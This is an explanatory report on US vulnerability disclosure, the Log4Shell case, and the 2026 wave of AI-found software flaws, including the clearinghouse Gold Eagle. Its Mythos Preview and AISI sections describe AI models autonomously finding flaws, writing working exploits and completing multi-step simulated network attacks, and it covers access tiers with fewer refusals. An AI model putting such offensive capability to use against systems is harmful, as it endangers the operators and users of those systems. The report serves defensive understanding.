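# Gold Eagle: the US government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found by AI

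## How software flaws were reported and fixed before 2026

Gold Eagle is a voluntary US government clearinghouse for reports of software vulnerabilities, many of them found by AI. It checks and ranks the reports and coordinates repairs across critical infrastructure, meaning sectors such as banking, power, water and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm the country. President Donald Trump ordered its creation in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, and the White House announced it on July 14. Gold Eagle joined a system in which companies, volunteers, a university centre and several federal agencies had handled software flaws for more than two decades.

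A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent, such as reading other people's files or running commands on someone else's machine. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has a patch, so called because the maker has had zero days to respond. Operators who have no patch, or cannot install one yet, may still have a workaround, a manual change to the product that temporarily blocks exploitation.

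### From private report to installed patch

In coordinated disclosure, a person who discovers a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, and the public learns of it only when a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. This is a compromise between publishing immediately, which would warn users and attackers at the same moment, and staying silent, which would leave users exposed to the next person who finds the vulnerability.

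The report normally goes to the vendor, the company that makes the product. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, it goes to the maintainers, the often unpaid people responsible for the project. A finder who gets no answer, or whose discovery affects many vendors, can ask a coordinator for help. Coordinators include the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA handles flaws in industrial control systems and medical devices as well as ordinary information technology, according to *CISA’s Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, a summary by AFCEA, a defence and security association.

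From 2020, the parties to a case could discuss it on VINCE, a web platform that CISA sponsored and CERT/CC hosted. In September 2026, CISA replaced it with VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Without a VINCE account, vendors could not see the reports that CERT/CC had received, and reporters could not write to vendors through the platform. CERT/CC told both groups in its *General Policy Questions* to expect a response within three days.

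The next step is validation, which means confirming that the vulnerability is real. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, help CISA with this. Their team leader, Kendall Bean (2026), wrote in *Insights into the CVD Process* that before anyone opens a case, an analyst checks whether the vulnerability is new by looking for an existing public entry and searching old cases and publications. The analyst then puts the vendor and the researcher in touch. Coordinators do not accept every report. CERT/CC may decline a valid one because the flaw is minor or its staff lack the time, and the finder then has to deal with the vendor alone.

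The vendor does its own check of the report, and both the vendor and the coordinator rank it against the others in their queues. They usually start with a severity score. CISA's *The Patch Factory*, a one-page map of the process, lists other considerations, such as how widespread the vulnerability is and whether attackers are already using it.

The vendor then writes and tests a patch while the parties keep the details private, which practitioners call an embargo. Meanwhile the coordinator may alert downstream vendors, whose own products contain the flawed component. CERT/CC also tells outside experts who can help, and sometimes critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the embargo normally ends 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. The centre shortens the period when attackers are already exploiting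 the flaw and lengthens it when the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It sets a deadline because, in its experience, researchers often feel they must publish on their own to force a vendor to act when there isn't one. It regards 45 days as already hard for a large organisation to meet.

Before publication, the vulnerability gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a unique number that helps everyone refer to the same flaw. The CVE programme began in 1999 with 321 records. CISA sponsors it and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it, but other organisations, called numbering authorities, assign most of the numbers. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* counted more than 400 numbering authorities in 40 countries. Vendors, open-source projects, research groups and coordinators can all become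 numbering authorities. CERT/CC prefers that vendors number the flaws in their own products, and assigns numbers itself when no affected vendor can or will.

On the agreed date the vendor publishes an advisory that explains the flaw and how to get the patch. The finder and CERT/CC may publish their own. The numbering authority fills in the CVE record, and within about an hour the record appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST maintains. NIST staff have traditionally added a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. An organisation's software can use that list to match the entry against the organisation's inventory. By April 2026 NIST had narrowed this work to the entries with the greatest potential impact, as NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains.

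Once a patch is ready, somebody still has to install it. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a table of what the finder, vendor, coordinator and "deployer" each do, assigns the last phase only to the deployer, who operates the vulnerable system. Installing the patch can be difficult for a hospital or a power company because the system may have no built-in way to update, the update may require exceptional downtime, or regulations may hinder it.

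### Severity, exploitation and urgency

Operators face more patches than they can install at once, so they need a way to decide which to install first. Before 2026, three tools helped them decide, each with different information.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score of 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The NVD scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw, such as how complex an attack would be and whether the attacker needs a login. That score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether a given organisation depends on the software. When a vendor announces a vulnerability without giving any details, NIST assumes the worst and assigns a 10.0, so a flaw can receive the top score because nobody outside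 the vendor can assess it.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists only flaws that attackers have already tried to use. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for a listing: the vulnerability has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence shows that someone has exploited it "in the wild", and a clear remedy exists. An attempted attack counts as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but a published proof of concept (code that shows how exploitation would work) does not. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that established the catalog, requires federal civilian agencies to fix every listed flaw, and CISA strongly advises everyone else to do the same.

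Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is a decision tree for determining how urgently to act on a vulnerability. In the version CISA (2022) published, an analyst first establishes whether there is no known exploit, a public proof of concept or active exploitation. The analyst then judges whether an attacker could automate the attack and whether success would give partial or total control of the software. Finally, the analyst grades the consequences for essential services and human well-being as low, medium or high.

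The decision tree has four possible outcomes. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same but with closer monitoring. "Attend" means patching sooner than normal and involving supervisors. "Act" means patching as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders. For a vulnerability that attackers can automate and that gives them total control, the outcomes are as follows.

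| State of exploitation | Low consequences | Medium consequences | High consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known exploit | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active exploitation | Attend | Act | Act |

The middle column shows why severity alone is a poor guide. The flaw and the damage it could do are the same in all three rows, yet the advice goes from routine maintenance to an emergency when attacks begin. CISA later began running CVE records through SSVC itself and publishing the results, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Announces CVE Enrichment Project ‘Vulnrichment’* describes.

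### Log4Shell, from 2013 to 2025

Log4j is a free, open-source component for Java programs that keeps a log of what the program does. Developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. In July 2013 a member of the open-source community submitted code for a feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers. The volunteers who maintain Log4j under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation reviewed the code and accepted it on July 18.

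The feature had no protection against malicious servers. An attacker who could get a chosen line of text into the log, for example by typing it into a login box, could make Log4j fetch code from a server they controlled and run it. This vulnerability, CVE-2021-44228, became famous as Log4Shell. It had existed for more than eight years before anyone reported it to Apache.

A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw to Apache by email on November 24, 2021, and included a proof of concept. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the Department of Homeland Security set up to study major incidents, reconstructed what followed in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many products contained Log4j. Its developers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects often do, and anyone could read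 their proposed changes from November 29. They added the fix to the source code on December 5 and tagged a trial version the next day, without a security advisory.

On December 9 a Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, posted a partly redacted screenshot of an exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not verify this. Reports of attacks soon circulated on Twitter. Apache published the patched version and the CVE identifier on December 10, earlier than planned. CISA urged users to upgrade the same day. The NVD's analysts gave the vulnerability a severity score of 10.0.

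The patch came 16 days after the report, well within CERT/CC's 45 days. But because the project worked in the open, a reader of its code could have learned of the weakness up to 11 days before users had an official release. The board found no evidence of exploitation before December 9, apart from activity that one company saw from December 1 and thought consistent with testing of the engineer's own proof of concept.

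Defenders lost most of their time getting the fix installed. Apache had no list of Log4j's users, and many organisations did not know which of their products contained it. Some found it in other companies' products and had to wait for those vendors to patch them. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was recording 400 exploitation attempts per second. CISA compiled a public list of vulnerable products and, on December 17, gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the problem. By December 28, researchers had reported four more vulnerabilities in Log4j, so teams that had just upgraded had to upgrade again. One cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

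Even an order with a deadline did not get every machine patched. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) describes how hackers whom the US government linked to Iran used Log4Shell to break into a federal civilian agency through an unpatched server. Government Technology's *CISA ALERT* dates the break-in to as early as February 2022. By then the patch had been available for about two months, and the deadline had passed at least a month earlier.

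Users also kept downloading the flawed version. According to ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*, Apache's president, David Nalley, told a Senate committee in February 2022 that there were still 10,000 such downloads an hour more than a month after the patch, roughly 30 percent of the total. *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, by the security vendor Sonatype, put the share for 2025 at about 13 percent, or some 40 million downloads. These figures don't measure how many running systems were at risk, but they do show that developers were choosing a vulnerable version long after a safe one was available.

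The Log4j flaw did less damage than many experts had predicted. As of July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, although it cautioned that no authoritative count of attacks existed. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

The board also concluded that a focused review in 2013 would have caught the flaw if the reviewer had enough experience with the security implications of that feature. The volunteers had no resources for such a review. Apache's developers told the board that automated security testing would not have found the flaw.

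Before 2026, only a small number of experts could find serious software flaws, and the work was slow. Attackers looking for new flaws needed much the same skills. Analysts could therefore take up cases one at a time, and unpaid maintainers could write patches in the hours they had. The disclosure system depended on serious reports arriving no faster than people could check them by hand, though this was rarely stated. That remained true until reports surged in 2026.

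## What AI models could find by the spring of 2026

AI models could already find real software flaws before 2026, but only in small numbers. In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent (a model that can run tools and act on the results), found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report. Big Sleep later used a lead from Google's threat-intelligence staff to find another SQLite flaw, which only attackers had known about. Google's *A summer of security* describes this as probably the first time an AI agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. By August 4, 2025, Google had reported 20 flaws that Big Sleep found in open-source software (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*).

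That same week DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the results of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), a scholarly analysis of the competition, explains that the teams' systems used language models to find and patch flaws in C and Java programs without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software (DARPA first gave the number as 70 and later corrected it). The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

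In February, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reported in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* that another AI system had found twelve new flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet. Expert teams, including one from Google, had audited OpenSSL for more than two decades. One of the flaws was older than OpenSSL itself and came from code its developers had inherited in the 1990s.

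### How Claude Mythos Preview searched for flaws

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks. Mythos Preview was one of the most capable models of its time, but Anthropic had not trained it specifically for security work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, attributes the model's skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

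To look for vulnerabilities, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet or other systems. The model rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants might get a 1, and a file that processed raw data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then started separate copies of the model on different files, beginning with the highest-rated, and asked each copy to find a vulnerability. This made it less likely that hundreds of copies would find the same flaw.

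Each copy of the model read the code, formed a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and ran the program to test it, repeating the process as necessary. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with steps to reproduce the failure. Another copy read the report and judged whether the flaw was real and whether it mattered to more than a handful of users. Human specialists checked the most serious findings before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

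Running the program is important because a language model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist. Most of the flaws in the April account were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects these errors as they happen, which makes false reports easy to reject. Many other flaws, such as a mistake in the rules about who may open a file, produce no equally clear signal, so confirming them takes more judgement.

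One of the memory errors was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg used a certain number to mark parts of a video frame as unassigned, but in an abnormal file the same number could refer to a real part of the frame. The program would then write outside its allotted memory and crash. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical because they thought an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit.

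The oldest flaw that Anthropic's researchers described had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a computer remotely. The researchers found it during a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

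### Exploits and the restricted release

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because the model could also write exploits. Anthropic had earlier asked its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

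A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters these programs, and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third step and none above it. Mythos Preview reached the highest step on ten fully patched programs.

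Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to run commands on another machine, and they had a working exploit by morning. The model also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of the main reasons for the model's restricted release. They were most concerned that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might have the advantage at first if companies released such models carelessly.

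Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

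Anthropic loosened the restrictions over the following months. On June 2 it extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it opened a broader programme, with three levels of access, that let security professionals apply to use its newest models with fewer safeguards.

### How many of the reported flaws were real

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's claim in April, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws and the company withheld the details of the rest. For some of the unpatched flaws it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had held a particular document at the time. The main evidence about quality came from 198 reports that Anthropic's contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in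 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent.

Anthropic reported on a larger sample on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical. Anthropic calculated that if the unchecked findings held up equally well, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical flaws.

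According to the update, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in total, mostly in the partners' own software. This total is harder to assess because Anthropic published only a few examples. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the rate of false reports better than that of human testers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla's result is the stronger evidence because its developers judged the flaws worth fixing.

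Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by May 22, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by the Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026). By November 2, the totals on Anthropic's dashboard (2026) had grown to 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, though the company knew of patches for only 629 of the vulnerabilities. These later totals cover all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos Preview.

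Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and judged 94.2 percent of them real. That percentage includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers did not intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosed findings to maintainers without an outside review.

Severity ratings were less reliable than the finding that a flaw existed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public records about five months after the launch. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

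Garrity also cited Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Mythos had produced five reports about curl. Three were false, one described an ordinary bug, and one described a real vulnerability. The example shows that a maintainer can have a much worse experience than the overall rate suggests, though five reports cannot represent thousands and curl may be an unusually difficult target.

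The April, May and September figures show that the first 198 reports gave too favourable an impression of Claude's severity ratings. Because the figures come from different samples, they do not measure a decline. Even if maintainers rated only half of the high-rated findings as high or critical, there would still be thousands of serious flaws.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI released its comparable model, GPT-5.5, to the public in April 2026 but restricted what people could do with it. In May it launched Daybreak, a security initiative that combines its models with its coding agent, Codex. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presents the initiative as a more open alternative to Anthropic's approach that still controlled access.

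OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes Daybreak's three levels of access. If ordinary users asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a published flaw, it would normally refuse or offer a safer alternative, such as a tool for checking whether a system was affected. Defenders whose identity and purpose OpenAI had verified could have the model write the exploit for use in a test environment. The most permissive level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialists with permission to test a system by attacking it, and came with closer monitoring.

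The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on May 7 to defenders of critical infrastructure, differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. The full version followed on June 22, and OpenAI said it was also more capable. It scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, it scored 39.5 percent, compared with 25.95 percent for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). OpenAI did not separate the effect of greater capability from that of fewer refusals.

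OpenAI's main figures for real software came from Codex Security, a tool that scans customers' code and proposes patches. Between March and June it scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automated process classified over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI did not say how many of these findings were serious or had been confirmed by outside experts, so the totals cannot be compared with Anthropic's. The company also reported that its models had helped defenders find and confirm vulnerabilities in Firefox, Safari, OpenBSD and other widely used systems, but gave no count.

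In August, OpenAI introduced a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and two more access levels (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested how well both companies' models could carry out an attack. That skill is related to finding unknown software flaws, but different from it.

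Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

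A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level. It scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That gap is too small to show which model was better. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both ranges, according to results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

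| Model | The Last Ones, complete attacks | Cooling Tower, complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI also estimated how quickly models were becoming able to complete longer security tasks, measuring a task's length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projections.

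A major limitation of these results is that nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Whether the danger was exaggerated

Governments reacted to Mythos within weeks. Anthropic had already discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials when it announced the model. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). Given this timing, Mythos appears to have been a major reason for the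 change in Washington, though other events added to the concern. On May 11, for example, Google announced that it had detected a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale.

Many of the security practitioners who spoke to Reuters for its May 20 article thought that the response went too far. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, described Mythos as a real technical advance but argued that policymakers were assuming too much about how its abilities would carry over to actual attacks. In his Semgrep post, *Mythos*, Evans wrote that free and flagship models could not easily match the Mythos model and that he was glad Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access.

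Other practitioners doubted that Mythos's abilities were as new as they seemed. One experienced vulnerability researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had for months, if not years, been finding more bugs than people could handle. The researcher acknowledged that Mythos could find more bugs with less detailed instructions, so users needed less skill.

Schneier went further in June. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check it. AISI's results support part of his argument, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the April version of Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out on April 30 that GPT-5.5 was already available to everyone. But AISI did not compare how many unknown flaws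 each model could find in real software. Mozilla's tenfold increase doesn't show that Mythos was better than its competitors either, because it was measured only against an older Anthropic model.

Some people also told Reuters that attackers would gain less than policymakers feared. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, said most threats still did not involve AI and criminals could already complete a ransomware attack in under an hour. Anthony Grieco, the chief security officer of Cisco, a Glasswing partner, said getting the most out of Mythos required a lot of computing power and a carefully built working environment. But Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected this barrier to disappear quickly.

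Evidence from the following months partly supported the sceptics. In October the security vendor Checkmarx reviewed incident and breach data from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft. It concluded in *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026) that AI was speeding up phishing, malware and ransomware, but that most breaches still came from familiar causes such as stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities. Breach reports cover earlier incidents, however, so they are weak evidence about attacks in the autumn of 2026. They also do not show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

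The researcher with early access told Reuters that the hard part was confirming flaws, deciding which mattered most and fixing them without breaking anything. Anthropic reached the same conclusion two days later, when people had still not carefully checked 4,450 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. In April, the company had suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind.

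## The flood of reports and the industry's own coordination projects, April to July 2026

By the spring of 2026, many people besides Anthropic were searching the same open-source code with similar tools, usually without knowing what anyone else had found. They sent their reports to the same maintainers, adding to the load from Anthropic's unchecked findings, and the confirmed flaws went into the same public databases.

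### Pressure on the public databases

The databases were already falling behind before Mythos Preview appeared. CVE submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). In the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST's staff added details to almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024.

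On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry in the NVD. According to SecurityWeek (2026), it now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, in software that federal agencies use, and in software that an earlier executive order defines as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for analysis. It also set aside the backlog from before March 1 and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had supplied one. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular entry. Until NIST analyses it, an organisation may have to work out for itself which of its products the flaw affects.

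The CVE programme had also nearly lost its funding. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that government money would run out and operations would stop the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026). Katie Noble, a board member from Intel, said the board had known nothing of a contract dispute.

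MITRE may accept only federal funds for this work, so a group of security veterans founded the non-profit CVE Foundation to find other funding. The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own database a month after the scare. At a security conference in March 2026, board members and congressional staff were still discussing how to prevent another lapse. Madison Ficorilli, a security manager at the code-hosting company GitHub, said there that maintainers on GitHub had received about 5,200 private vulnerability reports in the first 24 days of March, eight times the historical norm.

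### What maintainers received

In 2025, the complaint about AI reports was that they were false. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received so many invented vulnerabilities that the project ended its cash rewards for reports on February 1, 2026. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the invented reports had almost disappeared, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly everyone submitting them had used AI. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

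Although the reports had improved, the curl team confirmed about 15 or 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, roughly the rate before AI reports became common. A growing share of the rest described ordinary bugs. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that AI tools often supply a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be hard for reporters to produce, but are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. The maintainer has to make that judgement, often after reading hundreds of lines of repetitive explanation.

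By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg or a colleague had to check each claim and assess its importance. For each confirmed vulnerability, the team also had to write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory. It had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a single release, a record for the project. None of the vulnerabilities found in curl in recent years had been worse than medium severity, so the strain came mainly from the amount of work.

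The curl team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, as it had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Few projects that other software depends on had ever done this, and anyone who found a flaw in curl that month had to wait until August to report it. Stenberg described the pause as "fine" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

The Linux kernel's developers had more trouble with duplicates. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted on April 3, Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said that the private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. In 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Every day, two people using slightly different tools would report the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

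On May 17, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had already fixed the bug. The list's secrecy made this worse because reporters could not see each other's reports. Torvalds concluded that bugs found with AI are hardly secret, since somebody else has probably found them too, and that people should report them publicly, preferably with a patch. The kernel's new documentation also describes most of the bugs sent to the security team as ordinary, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026).

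Torvalds's argument goes against a basic assumption of coordinated disclosure, that a flaw reported privately will stay secret long enough for someone to fix it. If several people find the same flaw on the same day, an attacker may find it that day too. But publishing it immediately helps every attacker who hadn't found it. The projects that companies announced over the next two months kept flaws secret and tried to remove duplicates by collecting reports in one place.

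### Deconfliction with ten teams and a thousand packages

Merging duplicate reports saves the maintainer's time but not the time of the people who searched. Deconfliction is meant to save both by arranging in advance who scans which software. In an example with invented numbers, ten teams each have enough computing power to scan 100 of 1,000 packages.

| How the teams choose | Packages scanned at least once | Scans that repeat another team's work |
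|---|---|---|
| All pick the same 100 popular packages | 100 | 900 |
| Each picks 100 at random | About 651 | About 349 |
| Five divide 500 packages among themselves, five pick at random | About 705 | About 295 |
| All ten divide the packages | 1,000 | 0 |

In the random case, each team has a 90 percent chance of missing any given package. The chance that all ten teams miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, which leaves about 349 packages that nobody scans.

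The third row matters most for a voluntary scheme. When half the teams cooperate, coverage rises only from 651 to 705, because the other five keep scanning packages that the first five have already covered. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, made the same point about Gold Eagle in August, telling Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent." Independent researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they wanted.

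The example overstates the waste because it treats a second scan of a package as worthless. AI models don't find the same flaws on every run, and a package used in thousands of products should be scanned more than once. Chainguard, a security company that runs one of the industry projects, wrote in *Summer of Clearinghouses* that the findings people sent it rarely overlapped, although they were concentrated in the same few dozen libraries. The kernel list, by contrast, receives duplicates daily. Both accounts may be right, since everyone scans the same kernel codebase, while Chainguard receives findings about many packages and many old versions of them. Chainguard also has a commercial reason to stress how much each new member adds.

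### Lightwell

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell on May 28 and committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it. Red Hat named eleven early adopters, all financial companies, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase and Visa. Lightwell is a commercial subscription whose main service is backporting, which means adding a security fix to the older version of a package that a customer already runs. A bank can then remove the vulnerability without moving to a new version that might break its other software.

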